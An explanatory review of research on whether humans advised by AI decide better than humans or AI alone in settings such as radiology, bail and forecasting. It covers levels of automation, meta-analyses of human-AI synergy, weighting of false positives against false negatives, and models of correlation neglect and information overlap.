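# Advisory and delegated AI in high-stakes institutional decisions: the evidence

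## What does it mean for AI to advise, and what does it mean for AI to decide?

Courts, hospitals, lenders, forecasting bodies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can take away people's liberty or lives. They use it in two basic ways. Either a system gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who then decides, or its output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. Some of these systems are fixed formulas that turn a defendant's record and age into a risk score, some are neural networks that pick out tumours in images, and the newest are large language models, programs trained on text that can write a diagnosis and give reasons for it.

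Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that humans still make the final decision in many settings, especially where the stakes are high. This allows a person to catch the AI's mistakes, but also to overrule the AI when it is right. Researchers have to measure whether the two together make fewer mistakes than either alone, and the answer differs from field to field.

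### One hospital, three arrangements

Advisory AI gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. For example, a radiologist checking for cancer opens each chest scan, sees the software's estimate (say, a 70% chance of a tumour) and decides whether to call the patient back. If the radiologist departs from the recommendation, that is an override. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) call advisory AI "AI-assisted decision-making" in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

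Now suppose the software reads the scan and automatically sends the patient a letter, either asking them to come back or telling them that all is well. This is delegated AI, where the output takes effect without a person deciding the case. People bought the software and set the score above which it sends a recall letter, but no one looked at this patient's scan and decided whether to recall them.

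The third arrangement is partial delegation, in which the system decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people. For example, the software might clear scans it scores as almost certainly normal and send the rest to a radiologist, with or without its estimate. Partial delegation is a serious option. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded from their work with radiologists that, unless radiologists learn to use AI predictions better, the best design gives most cases to either a human alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a human with AI help.

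A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. Advisory AI always has a human in the loop. Under partial delegation, there is a human in the loop only for patients whose scans reach a radiologist. A manager who looks over the monthly recall figures is not in the loop for any patient. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

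Researchers do not all use "delegation" this strictly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, reported an experiment in which 240 people could either accept an AI's output or act independently, and they counted each acceptance as delegation. They reserved "consultation" for asking the AI for ideas while keeping the final choice. Under the stricter definition, their participants were taking advice, because a person still decided every case. This matters when comparing studies, because a finding about when people "delegate" may describe when they agree with an AI's advice.

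People can over-rely on AI advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system flags nothing, without enough checking. For example, a radiologist who hurries through scans the software hasn't marked will tend to miss the same tumours as the software. But following a wrong recommendation can be reasonable. If the software is right 95 times in 100 and the radiologist has no other information, accepting all 100 recommendations is the best available policy, even though it produces five cases of over-reliance.

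### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale its best-known form. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. At higher levels it may not inform them, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

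At both level 5 and level 6, a person can stop the action, so both have a human in the loop. But if the person doesn't respond, the recommendation takes effect only at level 6. For a radiologist with two hundred scans waiting, the step from 5 to 6 could matter more than any other on the scale.

Parasuraman and his co-authors split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation, because they thought a single number for the whole task was not enough. A hospital could automate the analysis almost completely and leave the choice of action to people. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A radiologist who checks a marked scan is doing a different job from one who searches an unmarked scan, even if both make the same choice at the end.

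Even four separate levels leave out who has authority over the decision, which can't be inferred from how much of the work a person does. A radiologist might leave all of the reading to software but keep the power to approve or refuse every recall. Another might spend the whole day measuring nodules and typing in the results, but have no say in who gets a letter because a score determines it.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found that people drew distinctions of this kind unprompted. They asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, such as booking travel or adjusting a health plan. Respondents who wanted the AI to take more of a lead also wanted more automation. But the amount of human collaboration they wanted had no independent link to the amount of automation, although a link would be expected if the two were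 opposite ends of one scale. One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that execution, involvement, leadership and authority "need not move together". These are stated preferences about hypothetical everyday tasks, so they support the distinction but don't show which combination works best.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels-of-automation frameworks predict much or offer useful guidance to designers of highly automated systems. They were replying to the engineer David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation as a central idea in human factors (the study of how people work with machines). A level is probably best treated as a rough label for who does what, since it leaves out the details that determine whether the arrangement works.

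### Formal authority and real influence

Whether AI advises or decides depends partly on how the choice reaches the person who makes it. Suppose a radiologist signs every report in a hospital, but software sorts the day's list so that scans with low scores come last, when the radiologist is tired. The software also fills in "no abnormality" as the default on most of them, and changing the default requires typing a justification. This is formally advisory AI with a human in the loop for every patient, but the software may be deciding most of the cases.

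In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes the same gap in business between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real influence, which is the power to shape it through ranking, filtering, summaries and defaults. For example, a recruiter approves a shortlist that the AI drew up, or a credit officer signs off on a risk score. Bader wants companies to record what the system ranked and filtered as well as who approved the outcome. His piece is an argument and does not measure the size of the gap.

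An AI's influence on decisions can be measured by comparing how often people agree with its recommendations with how often they would have made the same choices anyway. The agreement rate alone is a poor guide. A radiologist who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or may be checking carefully and finding that the software is nearly always right. Ben-Michael and his co-authors could make the comparison for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, because a trial there showed judges a computed recommendation in a random selection of cases and withheld it in the others. Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it, and made the choice it would have recommended in about 70% when they didn't. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This net figure can hide some cases in which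 seeing the recommendation moved a judge away from it, but it measures influence much better than the 75% does.

### The three-way comparison

To find out which arrangement makes fewer mistakes, a study has to measure the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with AI on comparable cases. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the result augmentation if the person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy if the person with AI does better than either alone.

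An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and her co-authors describe, shows how much these can differ. In both tasks, the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |

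In the hotel review study, participants gained 14 points from AI advice, but they would have gained 18 if they had accepted every recommendation without reading a single review. A study that left out the AI-alone result would have reported only the 14-point gain. Steyvers and Kumar, who call synergy "complementarity", ask why a person should be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside, if always following the AI would do better. Legal and ethical concerns can be good reasons to involve a person, but only the AI-alone result shows how much accuracy is lost by doing so. The question has practical importance because Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy on average across 106 experiments.

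Many studies leave the AI-alone arm out all the same. Some have a sensible reason: if the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, then augmentation is the practical question, and a hospital choosing whether to buy the software needs only two of the three figures. Others would find the third arm hard to run. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a report on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists liability, regulation and payment rules among the barriers to testing AI alone on live patients. (Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI, though the barriers are hardly in dispute.)

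It is often easier to run the software on old cases and score its answers. This works well for scans when biopsies or later follow-up have established who had cancer. It works less well in court, because when the judge imposed cash bail and the software would have released the defendant, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst that the AI-alone system could have done in the cases where it disagreed with the judge, and report a range for the difference between its performance and the judges'. The same method can assess any system that can decide the old cases, including one built after the experiment.

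### Two kinds of error and their price

So far "better" has meant "right more often", which is too crude for high-stakes decisions because it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A false positive is acting against a danger that wasn't there, such as recalling a healthy patient for more tests. A false negative is failing to act against a real danger, such as sending a patient with cancer home.

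Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and a radiologist working alone misses 12 of the cancers and recalls 40 healthy people. The false negative rate is 12/50 = 24%, and the false positive rate is 40/950 = 4.2%. Of the 78 people recalled, 40 (51%) are healthy. This is the false discovery rate, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Overall, the radiologist is right in 94.8% of cases, slightly less than the 95% the hospital would achieve by recalling nobody.

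Researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, to evaluate systems that give probabilities rather than a yes or no. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and lower is better. If the software gives a probability of 0.8 to a patient who has cancer and 0.3 to one who doesn't, its score is ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.065. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The Brier score penalises misplaced confidence, which simple accuracy does not. But it treats underestimates and overestimates alike, so a forecast of 0.1 for a patient with cancer adds as much to the score as a forecast of 0.9 for a healthy one.

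Hospitals and patients do not see those two mistakes as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore give each false negative a weight of 1 and each false positive a weight of *c*, so that the weighted total is false negatives + *c* × false positives. The table applies this to invented figures for the hospital's 1,000 patients. The last three columns give the weighted total when a missed cancer is as bad as one false alarm (*c* = 1), ten (*c* = 0.1) and fifty (*c* = 0.02).

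| Arrangement | Missed cancers | False alarms | Miss = 1 alarm | Miss = 10 alarms | Miss = 50 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 12 | 40 | 52 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Radiologist with AI | 8 | 60 | 68 | 14 | 9.2 |
| AI alone | 5 | 110 | 115 | 16 | 7.2 |

Which arrangement is best depends on how many false alarms a missed cancer is judged to equal. The radiologist alone is best below 5, the radiologist with AI from 5 to about 17, and the AI alone above that. The same radiologists using the same software therefore show synergy at a ratio of 10 to 1, augmentation without synergy at 50 to 1, and neither at 1 to 1.

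The bottom row isn't fixed, because the hospital can raise the score at which the software recalls a patient, which means fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. If the software's probabilities are reliable, the rule that does the least harm on average is to recall anyone whose chance of cancer exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. That threshold is 1 in 11 when a miss is as bad as ten false alarms and 1 in 2 when the two are equally bad. If a study compares cautious software with a less cautious radiologist, what it reports as a difference in skill may be a difference in the weights given to misses and false alarms.

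A trial also cannot supply the right value of *c*, which is a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest finding the values of *c* for which the data rule out that people do as well or better without the AI, then the values for which the data rule out that they do as well or better with it, and treating the values in between as undecided. This method still assumes that all misses are equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point to bail and radiology as fields where a few rare errors can do enormous harm. In such fields, it may be worth keeping a person who is less accurate than the AI on average, provided that the person catches those errors.

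## Does a person with AI advice do better than the better of the two alone?

A simpler version of this question, whether experts or formulas predict better, is almost a century old. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who used the records of 3,000 parolees to tally each one's favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, such as age and previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every parolee.

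For his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert, even though the expert had extra information in several of them. Meehl counted the remaining study as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a draw.

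Four decades later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies of medical diagnosis, parole violation, bankruptcy and much else. They called a study a draw unless the gap in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and 64 were draws. In most studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. The eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, so they didn't point to a field where experts reliably do better. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians did so in 6% to 16%. The 64 and 8 wins in the earlier count are 47% and 6% of the studies, the ends of those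 ranges that most favour formulas.

Some clinicians replied that comparing their judgment with a formula was needless because they used both. Grove and Meehl thought this avoided the problem. If the formula's result supports admitting an applicant to dental school and the committee wants to reject them, the school still has to choose. But comparing experts with formulas can't show whether an expert who sees the formula's result then decides better than the formula alone. Testing that requires a third arm in which experts see the result before deciding.

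### 106 experiments with all three arms

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with AI. They included only papers that reported all three results, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 separate comparisons, or effect sizes, because many experiments tested several kinds of advice or scored the results in several ways.

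Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or the quality of a piece of writing. To pool them, Vaccaro and her co-authors converted every comparison to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread among participants:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

N is the total number of participants in the two groups, and the standard deviation is pooled across both. The first bracket corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. With 100 participants it is 0.99, so it hardly matters. If people with AI get 70% of cases right, the AI alone gets 73%, and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, then g is about −0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels describe only statistical size, so a "small" effect on cancer screening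 could still matter a great deal.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. There was no synergy, because they did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). If the standard deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of the two.

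The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in decision tasks, where participants choose from a set of options or give a number. These tasks accounted for 336 of the 370 effects. Judges setting bail and radiologists deciding whether to recall a patient face this kind of task. Open-ended tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

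The baseline for the −0.23 assumes that someone already knows whether the person or the AI is better at the task, which limits what the figure shows. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than the AI alone by 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. An organisation that gave all these tasks to the AI would therefore probably not have done better than one that gave people AI advice. To do better, it would have had to hand over only the tasks at which the AI was stronger. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's view that many organisations struggle to tell which arrangement will work best, because they overestimate the systems they already have.

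### Who was better alone

The strongest predictor of synergy was which of the two did better alone. The AI did better alone in 249 of the 370 effects, and in those, people with AI did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In the other 121, people did better alone than the AI, and people with AI did better still, by 0.46.

In the tasks described earlier, the AI was more accurate than people working alone on the hotel reviews (73% against 55%) but less accurate on the bird images (73% against 81%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

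Rough arithmetic supports them, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent. In the hotel task, only the AI would then be right on about 33% of reviews and only the person on about 15%. A person who always knew whom to believe would add those 15 points to the AI's 73% and score 88%. A person who overrode the AI in a random quarter of their disagreements would score 73 + (15 − 33)/4 = 68.5%, almost exactly the 69% that participants scored with the AI's advice.

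In the bird task, only the AI is right on about 14% of images, so a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would improve from 81% to 95%. Participants reached 90%, gaining nine of the fourteen available points. The two tasks left about the same room for improvement over the better performer, but differed in how well people chose.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because people and AI often fail on the same hard cases. A person may then take the AI's agreement as fresh evidence when it rests on facts they have already counted (correlation neglect). The experiment was also unusual because Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants that the AI was 90% accurate and deliberately gave it low accuracy on two kinds of case. Someone who knows birds may spot such a pattern more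 easily than someone guessing about hotel reviews. Participants in the hotel task overrode the AI too often, even though they had been told it was more accurate than it was.

Part of the split also follows from the definitions. When the person is better alone, synergy and augmentation both compare the combined result with the person's unaided performance, so the positive result means that people gained from an adviser weaker than themselves. When the AI was better, people gained more over their unaided performance (0.74, against 0.40 when the person was better) but still finished below the AI. Moving only part of the way towards a better adviser would explain both the gain and the shortfall. Gaining from a weaker adviser is harder to explain without some skill at choosing when to follow it, at least where people pick between fixed options, because following weaker advice at random would lower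 their performance.

If this pattern holds, a hospital that upgrades to better software should expect its radiologists to make fewer mistakes, but the software alone to outperform them by a wider margin.

### Explanations, confidence displays and divided tasks

Researchers have worked hard to help people judge AI advice, mostly by showing them the reasons for a recommendation or how confident the system is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to synergy, and they suggest that the field put less effort into both. Experts also showed no more synergy than non-experts, and the form of the answer seems to have mattered more than any of these factors.

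| Feature of the experiment | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| Confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Answer is yes or no | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Answer is one of several categories | 180 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
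| Answer is a number | 24 | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |
| Sub-tasks assigned in advance | 4 | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The largest losses came with yes-or-no answers and numerical estimates, which are also the usual outputs of courts, lenders and forecasters. But the comparison isn't controlled, because experiments with yes-or-no answers differ from the others in many ways and the researchers tested each feature separately.

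The bottom row has only four effects because only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job from the start. In two of these, the combination beat both the person and the AI, and in the third, people wrote better summaries alone. Three experiments are far too few to rank ways of dividing the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the meta-analysis is mostly about advisory AI.

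### How far the average carries

An average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any single application, such as one hospital's software. Vaccaro and her co-authors estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than sampling error. The variance they report implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive.

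The augmentation figure of 0.64 is also uncertain, and probably too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the unaided person, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The same pattern did not appear for synergy, perhaps because researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that all 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session. An experiment of that size will rarely contain the one-in-a-thousand mistake that a hospital or court most fears. A referee objected that an early version of the meta-analysis neglected such rare errors (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour).

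The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, although the later figure is indistinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues call the rise a potential sign of progress.

### Feedback and learning

Berger and colleagues, who first posted their reanalysis in December 2025, think the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They rechecked all 74 papers and found only 10 in which participants learned the correct answer after they had decided. In most of the papers, participants got no practice either.

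Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was much stronger when the AI also explained its recommendations. In those cases, synergy was 0.30 with feedback (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to believe. This could be why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis, which combined cases with and without feedback.

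The idea that feedback helps is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The favourable estimate rests on 24 effects from four studies, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. On the other hand, most studies reported only an average over all trials, which would hide any improvement towards the end. In three datasets that recorded each trial, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

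High-stakes work often lacks such signals. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Language models

The newest meta-analysis covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The apparent progress up to 2023 therefore did not lead to synergy with generative AI.

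Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the synergy result rests on 54 experiments. Dropping eight outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the work. Augmentation was also higher with explanations, unlike in the earlier analysis. The researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses for future experiments because they tested many features without correcting for multiple comparisons.

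AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the figures, and it updates automatically as new studies appear. When a model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on similarly small samples. A more basic limit is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer the best available.

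A recent experiment, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), found evidence to the contrary. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying its answers. The paper attributes the gains to people's skill at getting useful material from the AI and checking it for errors. People working with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than those with GPT-4o, but by far less than the gap between the two models' solo scores would suggest.

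In a conversation, a person can ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake, which they can't do with a fixed recommendation. That may be why synergy appeared here when it usually doesn't. But GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a stronger model makes fewer errors for a person to catch.

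## How can accurate advice lead to a worse decision?

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a 50% chance of having a disease. The treatment has side effects, so it is worth giving only if the probability of disease is above 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The doctor has a blood test result and has examined the patient. An AI system has the same test result and a scan that the doctor hasn't seen.

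A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely a finding is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. Here the test has a ratio of 4, the scan 2, and the examination 1/6, which is below 1 and so points away from the disease. If the three findings are independent given whether the patient has the disease, the correct odds of disease are the starting odds (here 1) multiplied by all three ratios.

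| Opinion | Calculation | Odds | Probability | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 4 × 1/6 | 0.67 | 40% | No |
| AI alone | 4 × 2 | 8 | 89% | Yes |
| All the evidence, counted once | 4 × 2 × 1/6 | 1.33 | 57% | No |
| The two opinions multiplied | 0.67 × 8 | 5.33 | 84% | Yes |

The right decision on all the evidence is not to treat, and the doctor would have made it without the AI. The AI's 89% correctly summarises the test and the scan. But a doctor who multiplies the AI's odds by their own counts the test twice, which makes the odds four times too high, and so treats the patient. Dividing the odds by 4 would correct the mistake, but a doctor who sees only "89%" can't tell how much of it comes from the test.

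The double counting changes the decision only if the correct odds are between 0.75 and 3. If the examination had a ratio of 1/12, the doctor would reach odds of 2.67 instead of the correct 0.67, but would still withhold treatment.

### Correlation neglect

The doctor's mistake, counting shared evidence twice, is called correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it by asking people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6.

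Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows the 12 can work out the hidden numbers. But averaging the second set without adjustment gives 9.88, because every figure includes the 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The second group's answers showed significant double counting in nine of the ten tasks.

Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68, though most people were close to one end or the other. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the problem but barely changed the result (0.65). With only two computers, the median fell to 0. Most people answered correctly after seeing both kinds of set, so they could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed the overlap. The size of the effect is less certain, because two other versions of the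 four-computer task gave medians of 0.39 and 0.24.

These participants knew exactly which numbers overlapped, but a doctor using AI usually doesn't know how their information overlaps with the AI's. Experience may not help much either, because the true number in the example was 10, and the people who ignored the overlap came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found signs that radiologists in their experiment also ignored overlap.

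### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what advice could contribute from what people lose by using it badly. Let H be the person's information and A the AI's. The marginal value of the AI's information is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from adding A to H:

v(A | H) = (lowest expected loss using H) − (lowest expected loss using H and A)

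"Loss" here is a penalty for inaccuracy, such as the squared error behind the Brier score. The actual benefit of advice is then:

benefit = v(A | H) − misuse penalty

With squared error, the misuse penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the best estimate from the same information. In the doctor's case, the best estimate with all the evidence is 57%. Without advice, the doctor's estimate is 17 points below that, so using the advice perfectly would reduce the expected squared error by 0.17² = 0.029. With advice, the doctor's estimate is 27 points above it, a penalty of 0.27² = 0.073. Advice does harm on average when the penalties add up to more than the gains across all patients.

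An AI's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much it adds to an expert's judgment. A highly accurate system that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may add almost nothing. An AI with independent evidence can add much more. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify most treatments. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance.

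### Overlap and the three patterns

Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Amin and colleagues picture the evidence as a large pool of small, equally informative cues, from which the person and the AI each have some:

overlap λ = (cues that both have) / (all cues the AI has)

They then consider someone who estimates a quantity, knows how reliable the AI is, and makes only one mistake, which is to treat the AI's cues as entirely new. Let *p*, *h* and *a* be the amounts of information in the starting beliefs, the person's cues and the AI's cues. (Each is a precision, or 1 divided by the variance of the error.) The expected squared errors are:

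- Person alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- Person with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The term 2λa/T² is the error that overlap adds, and it disappears when λ is zero. A perfect reasoner with AI has an error of 1/(p + h + *n*), where *n* = (1 − λ)² / (1/a − λ²/h) is the AI's new information.

In one example, p = h = 1, so the person alone has an error of 0.5, and the AI has half as much information as the person (a = 0.5). At an overlap of 20%, the marginal value of the advice is 0.070 and the misuse penalty is 0.002, so the advice helps. At an overlap of 85%, the AI is just as accurate, but the marginal value is 0.004 and the penalty is 0.040, so the person does worse with the AI than without it.

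Two thresholds determine what happens as the AI improves. Advice begins to help once *a* exceeds (2λ − 1)(p + h), which is zero or less if the overlap is at most 50%. The AI alone does better than the person with AI once *a* exceeds:

[h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ

The table gives the best arrangement at three levels of overlap, again with p = h = 1. An AI strength of 1 means the AI has as much information as the person.

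| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Medium (67%) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With low overlap, even weak advice helps. With medium overlap, weak advice does harm because it mostly repeats what the person already knows, and stronger advice helps until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two, after which the AI should decide alone. High overlap begins at 75% in this example and at 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)) in general.

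A perfect reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, because they could always copy its answer. They would do better whenever they had relevant information that the AI lacked, though the advantage can be tiny. At an overlap of 45% and an AI strength of 2, the error is 0.331 for a perfect reasoner with AI, 0.333 for the AI alone and 0.363 for someone who ignores the overlap.

### Is automation inevitable?

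Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, AI alone must eventually make better decisions than people advised by it. But the threshold at which that happens rises if people learn to correct for overlap, or if the software shows which facts it used.

The conclusion also requires the overlap to stay above zero as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify a stable overlap by assuming that each new AI draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, so that it picks up familiar and unfamiliar facts in constant proportions. A new kind of sensor would change those proportions, and so would training an AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

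For the AI alone to overtake the person with AI, it must also be able to obtain most of what the person knows. In the low-overlap example, it overtakes them at a strength of 1.55, when it shares 45% of its information with the person. That shared part amounts to 0.70, or 70% of everything the person knows. If more than 30% of a doctor's information comes from things that no system records, such as how a patient walks into the room, the AI never reaches the threshold, however well it uses the rest.

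Finally, the comparison covers average accuracy when every case is handled under the same arrangement. It leaves out partial delegation and reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person in charge.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same six researchers, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and to people who give the AI's evidence too little or too much weight. In the extended model with even starting odds, the high-overlap pattern appears only at an overlap of 100%, while the other two patterns remain.

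They also found that distrust can protect people who ignore overlap. Weak advice can do harm once the overlap passes 50% for someone who gives the AI's evidence full weight, and once it passes 75% for someone who gives it half weight. But giving it half weight also means gaining less from a strong AI. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone does better than a person who gives its evidence half weight once it has 1.41 times that person's information. For someone who gives it full weight, the threshold is 1.62 times.

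### Do people use AI advice this way?

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. People with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% for GPT-4o alone, while people with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as that model alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by contrast, participants did better than GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues kept only cases where the AI committed to one answer, which may have favoured the AI.

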